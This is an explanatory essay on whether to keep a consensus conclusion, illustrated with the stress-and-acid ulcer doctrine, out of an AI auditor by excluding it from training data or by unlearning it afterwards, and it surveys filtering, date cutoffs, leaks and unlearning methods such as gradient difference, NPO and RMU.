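# Unlearning a Consensus Conclusion After Training Versus Never Training on It

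## Why keep a conclusion from an AI auditor?

An AI auditor is an AI model that people ask to judge whether the evidence supports a conclusion they hold, such as a medical doctrine, an economic forecast or a claim about history. A consensus conclusion is one that most of the relevant people already accept.

Language models learn from text that people wrote. A conclusion that most people accept appears in that text many times, often without an argument, and a model trained on it will tend to repeat it. When the model later endorses that conclusion as an auditor, its users cannot easily tell whether it weighed the evidence or repeated what people had written.

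Developers can respond by leaving the conclusion out of the training data (exclusion), or by training the model on everything and then changing it so that it no longer knows, or at least no longer shows, the conclusion (unlearning). Most research on these methods had other purposes, such as keeping hazardous knowledge out of models, so its findings apply only partly to a single accepted belief.

### Training and the never-trained model

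A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Its behaviour depends on its weights, usually billions of numbers that developers set by training. In pretraining, the first stage, developers run the model on a huge collection of documents and adjust the weights a little at a time to improve its predictions. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller collection, such as questions with suitable answers, so that the model can hold a conversation or carry out a task.

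*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents talkie, a model that went through both pretraining and fine-tuning. According to Willison (2026), its developers pretrained its 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931. They then fine-tuned it on instructions and responses extracted from reference works of the same period. This is exclusion by date, so apart from stray leaks, the training data contained no conclusions first reached after 1930.

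Owain Evans, who named such models "vintage", points out in the talk *Vintage Large Language Models* that pretraining teaches a model to imitate text, not to say true things. If a false conclusion fills the textbooks, the model therefore learns it as readily as a true one. The conclusion may also influence much of the model's behaviour, so a developer cannot simply find it and delete it.

*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) defines unlearning by comparison with a model that never saw the material to be removed. The forget set is the training data whose influence the model should lose, and the retain set is the rest. The never-trained model is the same kind of model, trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models, and the definition therefore compares distributions of models. Unlearning is exact if the models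 it yields have the same distribution as never-trained models, and approximate if the two distributions differ by no more than a stated tolerance.

Many papers use the word "unlearning" more loosely. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a "heuristic" branch of the field that aims for a model that refuses to produce content from the forget set. Yoon and colleagues would call that aim something else, and the distinction matters for auditing. A model that refuses to discuss what causes a disease would pass a test that checks only for refusal, but it would be useless for auditing theories about the disease. A model never trained on the consensus conclusion would discuss the subject freely and might even reach that conclusion itself.

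Critics of this standard usually object that nobody can afford to retrain a very large model just for comparison. Yoon and colleagues concede the cost, but reply that researchers should then name the best substitute they have, such as a smaller retraining study or a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the forget set, and state what the substitute fails to capture. Complete exclusion produces the never-trained model itself, which unlearning tries to approximate by altering a model already trained on the material.

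### The ulcer doctrine

Until the 1980s, doctors generally attributed stomach ulcers to stress and acid, and treated them mainly by reducing acid with drugs or surgery. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) dates the dictum "no acid, no ulcer" to 1910. Then two Australian doctors, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, studied biopsies from 100 patients and found a bacterium, later named *Helicobacter pylori*, in almost everyone with an ulcer or an inflamed stomach. The Nobel Assembly (2005), which awarded them the prize in medicine, attributes more than 90% of duodenal ulcers and up to 80% of gastric ulcers to the bacterium.

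The old view had evidence behind it. Drugs that suppressed acid did heal ulcers, and the infection can raise acid production. But the ulcers often came back because the bacteria were still there, and only eradicating them cured the disease.

Suppose a hospital in 1980 had an AI auditor trained on the whole medical literature, and asked it whether stress and acid cause ulcers. The auditor would very probably have answered yes. Its answer would have added little evidence, because it had learned that conclusion from the same profession whose work it was supposed to check.

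An auditor that didn't know the consensus that acid causes ulcers would have had evidence to weigh. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer studied 1,180 subjects and found no bacteria in the stomach lining, but his staining method was unsuitable for detecting spiral bacteria. Freedberg and Barron, who had seen such bacteria in ulcer patients, had already warned about the method in a paper that Palmer cited. Other researchers kept reporting stomach bacteria but treated them as accidental or as a consequence of the ulcer. Radomski and colleagues also list evidence on the other side: bacteriologists had proposed the wrong microbes, later workers could not replicate their results, and cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion appeared to treat ulcers. A fair auditor could have read all this and still favoured acid. The argument for withholding the consensus is only that the auditor's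 answer would have depended on the evidence.

### What agreement is worth

An illustrative calculation shows how much is at stake. Suppose the consensus conclusion has a probability of 0.8 before the audit (odds of 4 to 1), and an independent auditor agrees with it 90% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. The 20% covers honest mistakes, including any caused by misleading evidence such as Palmer's.

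The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the auditor's agreement supports the conclusion. It is the chance that the auditor agrees if the conclusion is true divided by the chance that it agrees if the conclusion is false, which here is 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. Multiplying the prior odds of 4 to 1 by this ratio gives odds of 18 to 1, or a probability of about 0.95.

If the auditor instead repeats the learned verdict in half of all cases and judges independently in the other half, it agrees 95% of the time when the conclusion is true (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) and 60% of the time when it is false (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2). The ratio of these rates drops to about 1.6, and agreement raises the probability that the conclusion is true to only 0.86.

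In general, let λ be the copying share, the fraction of cases in which the auditor repeats the verdict regardless of the evidence. Let a and b be the rates at which it would agree, judging independently, with a true and with a false conclusion. The likelihood ratio of its agreement is

L = (λ + (1 − λ)a) / (λ + (1 − λ)b)

and a prior probability p becomes pL / (pL + 1 − p). With the same numbers as before:

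| Copying share λ | Likelihood ratio of agreement | Probability after agreement | Chance that the auditor objects to a false conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 0.95 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 2.3 | 0.90 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.86 | 40% |
| 0.75 | 1.2 | 0.83 | 20% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0% |

The philosopher Alvin Goldman analysed the case in the bottom row for human experts in *Experts* (2001). He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and proves that learning that a follower agrees with the guru should not change a listener's confidence in the guru's view. The proof also covers a follower who echoes the guru only 40% of the time, provided that the echo is just as likely when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right.

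In this model, copying only produces agreement, so at any λ below 1 an objection is as strong evidence as it would be from an independent auditor. It lowers the probability that the conclusion is true from 0.8 to about 0.33. But copying makes objections rarer, and at λ = 0.5 the auditor misses 60% of false conclusions, compared with 20% for an independent auditor.

Removing the conclusion can also do more harm than good. Suppose it damages the auditor's grasp of the subject, so that the auditor agrees with true conclusions 70% of the time and with false ones 45% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 1.56, slightly worse than that of the competent auditor that copies half its verdicts.

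When one auditor is doubtful, asking several helps only if their errors are independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten AI judges choose the better of two responses in 1,133 pairs with trusted answers. They built the judges from five freely downloadable models, using two styles of prompt for each. The errors of any two judges correlated at 0.21 on average. By a standard approximation, n judges with average error correlation ρ provide as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, so these ten were equivalent to about 3.5. Three stronger models from different companies were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, making them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

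The experiment compared different models' judgments of which response was better. It did not identify why the models share errors, so it does not show that they took those errors from people. But the shared errors do mean that adding a second auditor from another company is a poor remedy for an auditor that copies conclusions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a case closer to auditing, in which one model grades another's answers. The grader marks a wrong answer correct when it would have given the same answer, so it overrates models weaker than itself.

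A serious objection to withholding the conclusion is that an auditor could know it without merely copying it. In Goldman's account, a second expert who knows the first expert's opinion can still add evidence by thinking of objections the first never considered and finding that they fail. An auditor that knew the ulcer doctrine might in principle have tested it well. However, the people interpreting the result see a verdict and an argument, and cannot readily tell which came first. Keeping the conclusion from the auditor is a way to lower λ without having to infer it from the auditor's explanations. Whether anyone can measure λ directly is a separate question.

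### Return and residual influence

Two questions decide how well either route keeps λ down: whether the conclusion can return, and whether it still acts unseen.

Unlearning may leave a conclusion in the weights in a form that the model no longer uses, and later training may bring it back. Whoever deploys an auditor will probably train it further to fit the job. If light fine-tuning (far less training than the original) restores knowledge that the new material did not contain, this recovery shows that the unlearning was shallow. Re-teaching is different, because the new material contains the conclusion and the model learns it again, so the result is not evidence about what was left in the weights. Feng and colleagues found that some common tests of unlearning do not distinguish recovery from re-teaching.

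Residual influence is the effect that a test of recall would miss. After unlearning, an ulcer auditor might be unable to name stress or acid as a cause under any questioning, yet still dismiss curved bacteria in a biopsy report as contamination, because thousands of papers had taught it that habit. Yoon and colleagues give a parallel from mathematics, in which a model that learned from another developer's worked solutions without permission might refuse every problem in that collection after unlearning and still keep the general skill it gained there. Return raises λ from the day of the later training, whereas residual influence can keep it high from the start.

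Exclusion has milder forms of both problems. An auditor that never learned the conclusion has nothing to recover, but the conclusion can still leak in through documents the developers missed, later training, or text that a user supplies. Evans also notes that the archive bears a "shadow of the future", because what people preserve depends on what they care about.

### Remembering and working out

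Much unlearning research concerns hazardous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. In these cases, the developer wants the knowledge to be unavailable by any means, so the safeguard fails if the model reconstructs the procedure from ordinary biology.

An auditor, by contrast, must not remember the conclusion but may work it out, and if it does so from the evidence, its agreement is useful. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes a test of scientific discovery based on the same distinction. The tester picks a known result and makes a model unlearn it together with its forget-closure, meaning the paraphrases, supporting steps and chains of consequences from which the model could rebuild it. The tester then gives the model only basic axioms and tools, asks it to derive the result again, and checks the attempt with a proof checker or a hidden set of test cases. The paper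 contains no experiments.

The idea fits mathematics better than medicine. Removing a theorem and its lemmas leaves the axioms as a fair starting point. But the steps that support an empirical conclusion are largely the evidence itself. The surgeon Lester Dragstedt, for example, showed that high acidity alone could produce ulcers. If the developers removed that finding along with the doctrine, the auditor would lose the best argument that acid causes ulcers and become biased against that view, an error known as overcorrection. If they kept every paper that reported the finding, they would also keep many sentences that state the doctrine outright. An auditor's forget set should therefore include conclusions but not observations, although scientific papers rarely separate the two.

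Others have proposed testing whether an AI system can work out a conclusion, rather than remember it, by withholding that conclusion. *The Einstein Test* describes a procedure in which an expert committee chooses a historical breakthrough and the system receives only the knowledge available before it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested training a system on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it derives general relativity, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*.

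Such tests have two advantages over an audit. The examiners know the right answer, so they learn something about the system when it fails. When an auditor fails to reach a consensus conclusion, the conclusion may be wrong or the auditor may be weak. A breakthrough also has a date, and ending the training data at that date removes it cleanly. The ulcer doctrine, however, developed alongside ulcer research over most of a century. Even talkie's cut-off at the end of 1930 comes two decades after "no acid, no ulcer", and a cut-off early enough to remove the doctrine would also remove Dragstedt's experiments and the bacteria that Freedberg and Barron saw.

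## How is a conclusion kept out of training?

A developer who wants to exclude a conclusion must first decide which texts contain it. Deleting every sentence that blames acid for ulcers would not be enough, because a model could infer what doctors believed from thousands of other sentences. To test scientific discovery, Yang defines a forget-closure, a five-part list of what else would have to be removed. The ulcer examples below are illustrations, but the dictum and Dragstedt's finding are real.

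| Part of the forget-closure | For a theorem | For the ulcer doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Direct statements | The theorem and its proofs | A textbook sentence stating that excess acid causes ulcers |
| Paraphrases | The same theorem in other words | "No acid, no ulcer" |
| Supporting steps | Lemmas that entail the theorem | Dragstedt's finding that high acidity alone could produce ulcers |
| Chains of reasoning | Facts that together yield the theorem | A guideline prescribing acid-reducing drugs, plus the remark that good treatment removes the cause |
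| Same-answer sets | Other formulations with an equivalent answer | An exam question asking which secretion to reduce so that ulcers stay healed |

Chains of reasoning that rest on the conclusion are probably the largest part of the material to remove, and the hardest to find. A treatment guideline may prescribe antacids without mentioning the doctrine that acid causes ulcers. An advertisement that promises ulcer patients relief from an antacid implies the same doctrine, but no medical database lists the advertisement. A research paper may measure only acid in ulcer patients because its author assumed that acid was the thing to measure. The paper never states the doctrine, but a model trained on a thousand papers like it will learn to connect ulcers with acid.

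In one proposed pilot, Yang would remove the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, a fast way to find a string of characters in a long text, from the training data, along with its explanations, paraphrases and code templates. An expert could list that material, but nobody could list everything that leads a reader to think stress causes ulcers, because that idea can appear in novels and office jokes as well as in journals.

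### Separating the verdict from the evidence

For an auditor, developers would have to remove statements of both the verdict and its opposite but, unlike in Yang's test, keep supporting steps such as Dragstedt's finding. If they deleted every "acid causes ulcers" but left every "acid does not cause ulcers", the auditor would be trained on the evidence and only the dissenting verdict. It would then learn the dissent as other models learn the consensus, which would be an overcorrection.

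Even if sentences were sorted perfectly, the conclusion could still influence the remaining text, because people who believed it made many of the observations and their beliefs affect their wording. A pathologist who regards stomach bacteria as accidental may write "contaminated sample" where another would write "curved bacteria in the mucus". The first phrase looks like an observation but contains a judgement. If the paper never describes the bacteria, no editing can recover what the pathologist saw.

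Researchers' beliefs also affect what they measure. Researchers who think acid causes ulcers will mostly study acid, so even with every conclusion removed, their papers would mention acid often and bacteria rarely. A model trained on those papers could learn that acid matters more. Filtering cannot add biopsies that nobody took, but it can preserve the details that let an auditor discount a weak study. Palmer's failure to find bacteria counts for much less once the reader knows which stain he used, and a filter that deleted methods along with conclusions would remove that detail.

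### Filtering whole documents

The most thoroughly documented way to exclude a subject is to delete the documents that discuss it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of models with 6.9 billion weights. Their full procedure has two steps:

1. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. A program then searched every training document for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the pretraining collection, stayed in without further review.
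2. A small classifier, a model trained to sort texts, scored each remaining document. Those above a set threshold went out. The researchers had trained the classifier on 198,184 examples of hazardous biology, ordinary biology and general text.

The strong filter skipped the second step, the classifier, and deleted every document the keyword list flagged. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the documents in a shorter final phase, which had more scientific and instructional text. A weaker version used the classifier in the final phase and deleted only 4.96% of the documents there, because the classifier cleared nearly half of those the keywords had flagged.

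Both filters removed most of the target knowledge without measurable harm to unrelated abilities, and the filtered models also resisted later fine-tuning well. But a keyword list identifies a whole subject, and a consensus conclusion is only one position within it. Papers defending and attacking the ulcer doctrine all use the words "acid", "stomach" and "ulcer". The strong filter would delete them all, so the auditor would be trained on neither the doctrine nor the evidence.

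The classifier is more promising because it responds to meaning as well as vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs to tell hazardous biology from other text, so it still sorts by subject. To exclude the ulcer doctrine, developers would need training examples labelled by what they assert. But most research papers contain both evidence and a conclusion, so keeping or removing a whole paper would be the wrong decision for part of it.

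One way around this is to delete all ulcer research from the training data and give the auditor the evidence when the audit begins. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt. This ability makes filtering a weaker safeguard against weapons, but an auditor depends on it. Levine and colleagues tested a more extreme case by showing a few Python programs to models trained on pre-1931 text. The models could then write some correct programs, though they did far worse than models trained on the web. An auditor that first encounters gastroenterology in its prompt might likewise follow the evidence but judge it poorly.

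The same ability means the prompt can leak the conclusion. Including a review article that endorses the doctrine in the evidence file, or asking the auditor to "confirm" the doctrine, exposes the auditor to what people think. Developers would have to filter the audit materials as strictly as the training data.

### Filtering words within documents

A finer filter can delete part of a document and keep the rest. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes one that works on single tokens. One reason to try this was that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had accidentally learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in its English training documents. A document filter would have had to delete a great deal of English to prevent that.

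Rathi and Radford tried to remove a model's medical abilities while preserving its abilities in biology. They trained a classifier to label each token as medical or not, and compared two ways of handling the medical tokens. Masking keeps them in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal replaces them with a placeholder, so they never reach the model.

One study varied the share of deleted text from 3% to 50% in models with 521 million weights. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced biology ability less than filtering documents. In the study's largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, token filtering limited medical ability to the level an unfiltered model reaches with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

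Token filtering comes closest to what an auditor needs. In the invented sentence "Of 40 patients given the drug, 31 healed, which confirms that acid causes ulcers," a token filter could hide everything after "healed" and keep the result. Removing the words would suit this purpose better than masking them. Masked words stay in the model's input, so the model can still absorb the conclusion while learning to predict the next sentence. Rathi and Radford also warn that masking may let a model form a useful idea of the masked words from their context.

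A capable model may still learn a removed conclusion if a blank follows the acid measurements in thousands of papers. The classifier would also have to recognise when a sentence moves from reporting a result to interpreting it, which is much harder than telling medicine from other subjects.

Filtering mistakes also matter more here. If 100,000 passages express the doctrine and the filter catches 99% of them, 1,000 remain. Rathi and Radford show that a poor classifier can still work if developers lower its threshold, which also deletes more text that should be kept. That text was mostly replaceable in their experiment, but for an auditor it may include the only report of a crucial experiment.

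### Cutting by date

With a date cutoff, developers don't have to recognise the conclusion in each text, because they discard everything written after the cutoff, including every paraphrase and every paper that takes the conclusion for granted. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights, this way on about 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98% of that text came from books in Harvard's libraries.

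Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, applied the method to recent years. They trained twelve models of 1.3 billion weights on about 100 billion tokens each, one for each yearly cutoff from 2013 to 2024. They sorted web pages by the date a program copied them. A page copied in 2015 may date from the 1990s, but it cannot contain anything from 2016, so dating it too late does not expose a model to text from after its cutoff.

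A series of this kind suits a conclusion that formed quickly and recently, unlike the ulcer doctrine. If economists agreed in 2020 on the cause of some event, a model with an earlier cutoff could examine the data without knowing their conclusion. Its developers would have to supply any evidence from after the cutoff in the prompt.

Yan and colleagues also measured what a model gains from training on text about a period. They had their models rate 61,290 news headlines about companies from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral for the company's share price. When each headline was rated by a model whose training data ended before the headline's year, a rating one standard deviation better was associated with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. When the 2024 model rated all the headlines, the figure rose to 0.330. The researchers think better training data is unlikely to explain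 the gap, because they trained every model from scratch on about the same amount of text.

More likely, the 2024 model had read about what happened next, and this knowledge partly shaped its judgement of the headlines even though nobody had asked it to recall anything. Knowing the accepted conclusion could similarly affect how an auditor reads a biopsy report. The effect is easier to detect with stock prices because the outcome is a number and there are thousands of trials.

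### Leaks in old books

A date cutoff can let in later information because old documents can contain newer text. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, a version of talkie answered Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed some of his New Deal laws, although its training data was supposed to end in 1930. Levine and colleagues had already run a filter that searched documents for anachronistic phrases. The version with 13 billion weights could also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

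Levine and colleagues identify two main ways that later text can get into a corpus of old documents. A modern document may have the wrong date in the catalogue, or an editor may have added an introduction or footnotes to an old one. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives the example of a 1925 book with a new preface in its 1960 edition. Such a preface could be a particular problem for an auditor, because editors of old scientific works often explain which of the author's views turned out to be right.

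The conclusion can also enter the training data when developers convert scanned pages into text. Older software makes many mistakes in this step. Newer systems built on AI models make fewer, but Levine and colleagues found that they sometimes insert modern facts that are not on the page.

Luo and colleagues removed many smaller traces from TypewriterLM's books, including donors' details and library stamps with names, mottoes and catalogue numbers. They also removed web addresses, publishers' lines from title pages, and the names of editors and shorthand writers. They report that an earlier model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google".

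After this cleaning, TypewriterLM still contained knowledge of the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced this knowledge to periodicals and other series. Library catalogues may date every volume of a series by the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s can be listed as Victorian. Medical journals are also long-running series, so this error is especially relevant to auditing a medical doctrine.

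Such leaks are rare by the available measure. Luo and colleagues tested several historical models on events after their cutoffs, and none scored above 0.9%, even with lenient marking. But the models also scored poorly on events before their cutoffs, where TypewriterLM's best score was about 20% with the same marking, so a low leakage rate partly reflects poor recall. The researchers add that their test would miss a leak of later social values, since these are not dated events. It could miss an accepted scientific conclusion for the same reason.

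In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) describes trying to build a model of classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840 from books with no reliable dates. Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This rule placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The resulting collection contained almost nothing from the two centuries before 1840 and a good deal from the century after it.

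For the second attempt, Liu had a modern language model classify 9,643 books by title, category, length and opening characters. Liu then used rules to drop any book with several references to later reigns or modern scholars, and to delete individual paragraphs with such references. The name of the Guangxu reign (1875–1908) occurred 2,633 times in the first collection and not at all in the second.

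Liu points out that this result only confirms that the rules ran, because the rules were used to search for the same name. So Liu did a second audit, looking for signs that the rules had not used, and found at least four whole books from after 1840, prefaces from 1914 and 1921, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. None of Liu's tests on the finished model revealed this material.

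Developers of an auditor should copy that second audit. If they filter for "acid causes ulcers" and then search for "acid causes ulcers", they will find nothing. They need someone else to choose the search terms, preferably someone who has not seen the filter.

### Leaks through instruction data

Fine-tuning can also introduce the conclusion, because most developers now use existing AI models to write or grade the examples, and those models were trained on the consensus. Levine and colleagues first fine-tuned talkie on old reference works, but even they then used one Claude model to score its answers during further training, and later trained it on conversations with another. They concede that this shaped its behaviour anachronistically, and report that an earlier version answered in the bullet-point style of web articles after the process.

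A grader could pass a conclusion to the auditor as easily as a style. If the grader treats acid as the cause of ulcers, it may give higher marks to answers that do the same, and the auditor will learn to give such answers without ever being trained on a statement of that view. Levine and colleagues hope to eventually use historical models as the graders.

Luo and colleagues used a stricter remedy for TypewriterLM. They built each answer from a passage in a historical source, using only words from that passage and a short list of grammatical words such as "the" and "this". Any number in the answer also had to appear in the passage. A program checked each answer and discarded those that broke the rule, though it made allowances for things like words the scan had split in two.

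Luo and colleagues began with 1,000 such answers. A modern model wrote a question to fit each one, and human reviewers checked the questions for later knowledge. They then trained their own 1913 model on these pairs to write questions for many more answers. They kept the 287,860 pairs that a modern model judged coherent. Yan and colleagues used a similar rule for DatedGPT, with about 60,000 pairs for each year.

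The rule works well against new names, since no answer can mention *Helicobacter pylori* if the source passage does not. But it checks only words, and a consensus conclusion may combine old words in a new way. Suppose a passage reads, "We sought the cause of ulcer and measured the acid." A modern model could turn this into "Acid is the cause of ulcer" without using a forbidden word. For an auditor, the program would also have to check that the passage supports the answer, or developers would have to copy answers word for word from the passage. Luo and colleagues copied answers this way for 15 dialogues taken from parliamentary debates.

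Modern models can also influence the data by sorting it. Liu's classifier returned only labels, so none of its own text entered the collection. This is safe enough for deciding whether a book is older than 1840. But if a classifier used to separate evidence from conclusions treats the consensus as fact, it may label "acid causes ulcers" as background and leave it in the training data.

### A model that never reads about consciousness

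The project closest to excluding a contested idea from training concerns consciousness. Language models sometimes describe inner experiences, but these reports are weak evidence because the models were trained on many human descriptions of such experiences. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) considers what a model would be like if its training data contained nothing about qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the redness of a rose. It credits the question to Altman, the head of OpenAI. The excluded material would include mentions of thinking, understanding, reasoning and perception.

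In 2026 two authors proposed to train such a model. They would first divide texts into classes, ideally with the help of philosophers, and decide which classes to exclude. They would then flag the texts with a combination of methods, including analysis by language models. An independent tester would try to get mentions of consciousness past the filter. The authors would publish the cleaned data and everything they had removed, so that others could check their decisions.

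The computation would cost an estimated $3–30 million for models large enough to give meaningful results. The planned model would have about a trillion weights, and preparing its data would cost about another $1 million. A small experiment costing under $100,000 is planned first. It is not yet settled how to fine-tune the model without bringing the idea back.

Critics of the plan object that ordinary prose already contains the idea of an inner life. Fiction is full of people who wonder, remember, want things and hide their thoughts, and any first-person narrator implies an inner life. A filter strict enough to remove all this would leave the model with a very strange picture of human beings, and it might not understand the questions put to it. A looser filter would leave enough for the model to reconstruct the concept, and its answers would then mainly depend on how strict the filter was.

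Another researcher, who had already trained models of about 3 billion weights for the same purpose, found it quite difficult to build filters that caught everything. The worry was that if a model reported experiences, someone might search the published data and find a document about consciousness that the filter had missed. If an auditor endorsed a disputed consensus, people would search its training data in the same way, and a single missed textbook could cast doubt on its independence.

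Excluding the ulcer doctrine should be easier. A model can train without any novels in which an overworked manager has an ulcer and still understand people. The words "acid" and "ulcer" can stay, since only the accepted link between them needs to be removed. Other conclusions, like those about consciousness, are harder to exclude. Reports that growth "disappointed" or that the economy "recovered" imply that economic growth is good for a country, and a filter that removed them all would leave little economic news to learn from.

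The proposal also includes a suggested control, which is to train a second model with the same procedure but a different philosophical concept removed. One critic would run that experiment first, with a concept such as love. An auditor's developers could adopt this control by excluding a conclusion that is certainly true and well supported by the remaining evidence. If the model cannot reach that conclusion from the evidence, its failure to reach the disputed one is no reason to doubt the consensus.

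## How is a conclusion unlearned after training?

Unlearning starts from a finished model. In most methods, the developer fine-tunes it on the forget set and the retain set with opposite aims. The methods differ mainly in what they train the model to do with the forget set.

### Making the conclusion improbable

Suppose the forget set contains the sentence "The main cause of ulcers is acid." At each point in the sentence, a language model uses the preceding words to give each possible next word a probability. Its loss is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave the actual words, so worse predictions produce a higher loss. If the model gives "acid" a probability of 0.6, the value for that word is −ln 0.6, or about 0.5.

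Ordinary training lowers the loss. Gradient difference raises it on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set, by minimising

−L_forget + α·L_retain

where α sets how much the retain set counts. After some training, the model might give "acid" a probability of only 0.01, and the word's contribution rises to 4.6. Meanwhile the second term penalises the model if it becomes worse at predicting, say, a report of Dragstedt's experiments. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tuned α so that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5%.

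The loss on the forget set has no upper limit, so lowering the probability of "acid" from 0.01 to 0.0001 still improves the objective. Training also pushes down the probabilities of the other words in the sentence, including "the" and "cause". *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) reports that the model collapses without the retain term, and that even with it the balance between forgetting and retaining is fragile.

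A popular alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), slows down as the model forgets. The formula in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) implies that NPO multiplies each step by 2r^β / (1 + r^β), where β is a setting and r is the current probability of a forget-set text divided by its probability under the original model. With β = 1, the multiplier starts at 1 and drops to about 0.18 once the text is a tenth as probable as before.

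Gradient difference and NPO don't aim for the right target for an auditor, which is the probability a never-trained model would give. That model might still give "acid" a probability of 0.2, because some of the evidence favours it. Nothing in either method stops the probability at 0.2, and an auditor that ends up at 0.01 has overcorrected and is biased against the doctrine. The methods also don't control where the lost probability goes. It could move to "infection", "stress" or a nonsensical word.

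### Scrambling the model's activations

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes how the model processes the forget set internally. A language model passes each word through a series of layers, and each layer turns it into a long list of numbers called activations. RMU picks one layer and a random list of numbers, u, and minimises

‖h(forget) − c·u‖² + α‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²

Here h stands for the activations of the model being trained, h₀ for those of the original model, and c for a constant that sets the size of the target. The double bars denote distance.

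If each word had only two activations, and "acid" in the ulcer sentence produced (3, −1), its squared distance from a random target of (5, 2) would be 2² + 3² = 13, which training would reduce towards zero. Training would also move "ulcers" and "cause" towards (5, 2), so the later layers would receive nearly the same numbers for every word, and those numbers would carry little information about the sentence. For a retained sentence such as "Acid dissolves limestone", the second term penalises any change from the original activations. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that such steering makes the model less confident in its next word, so that its answers are wrong or nonsensical.

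An early version called CUT used a more meaningful target. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, recorded the model's activations for prompts that called it a novice or an expert at a hazardous subject, then pushed its activations on the forget set in the novice direction. In a model with 7 billion weights, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about biological weapons fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%, while accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But the model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology, the ordinary subject closest to the hazardous one.

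If an ulcer auditor lost its knowledge of gastroenterology in the same way, it could not audit the evidence. RMU can also turn words from the forget set into triggers. Dang, Hoang and colleagues found that a single such word in an otherwise harmless question can disrupt an unlearned model's answer, with NPO as well as RMU. They make the model less sensitive to those words by adding small random noise to the activations of retained text during unlearning. An ulcer auditor would need this protection because "acid" and "ulcer" would appear on nearly every page of the evidence.

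### Training on incorrect answers

A third approach is ordinary training on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger turned each incorrect option in their multiple-choice questions into a plain sentence. For the ulcer doctrine, the model might train on "The main cause of ulcers is cold weather" and "The main cause of ulcers is tight clothing". In their experiments, this method reduced accuracy on the forget set less than gradient difference or RMU did.

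*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (Sun, Manakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that training on false statements adds knowledge instead of removing it. By its definition, unlearning should leave a model as uncertain about the answer as a model never trained on it. False statements move probability to a few wrong answers, but the link to the right one remains, and a question that rules out the wrong answers can expose it. A model that answers "cold weather" to an open question may still choose "acid" from a list.

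Their own method trains the model to give equal probabilities to all the options in multiple-choice questions about a person. A model with 8 billion weights trained this way declined to answer open-ended questions about people it was supposed to forget 93% of the time. This suits privacy, but equal probabilities would poorly represent ignorance about ulcers, because someone who had never heard the doctrine would still think acid a likelier cause than tight clothing.

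### Adjusting the output without changing the weights

Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, leave the large model as it is and correct its output word by word. They wanted to test financial forecasts on past years without letting the model use its knowledge of what happened next. Their method adds two small models, one fine-tuned on material to forget and the other on material to keep. Before the large model chooses each word, a program adjusts its score for every candidate:

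new score = large model's score + α × (keep model's score − forget model's score)

A higher score means a higher probability, and α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the large model scores "acid" at 5 and "infection" at 3. If these are the only options, "acid" has a probability of 88%. The forget model, trained on texts that state the doctrine, scores "acid" at 4, and the keep model scores it at 2. Both score "infection" at 1, so its score in the large model stays at 3. With α = 1, the new score for "acid" is 5 + (2 − 4) = 3, and the two causes become equally likely. With α = 2, the score for "acid" drops to 1 and its probability to 12%. Merchant and Levy note that some value of α would reproduce the never-trained model exactly if the two models' scores differed in this simple way. But without a never-trained model for comparison, a developer cannot tell whether α should be 1 or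 2.

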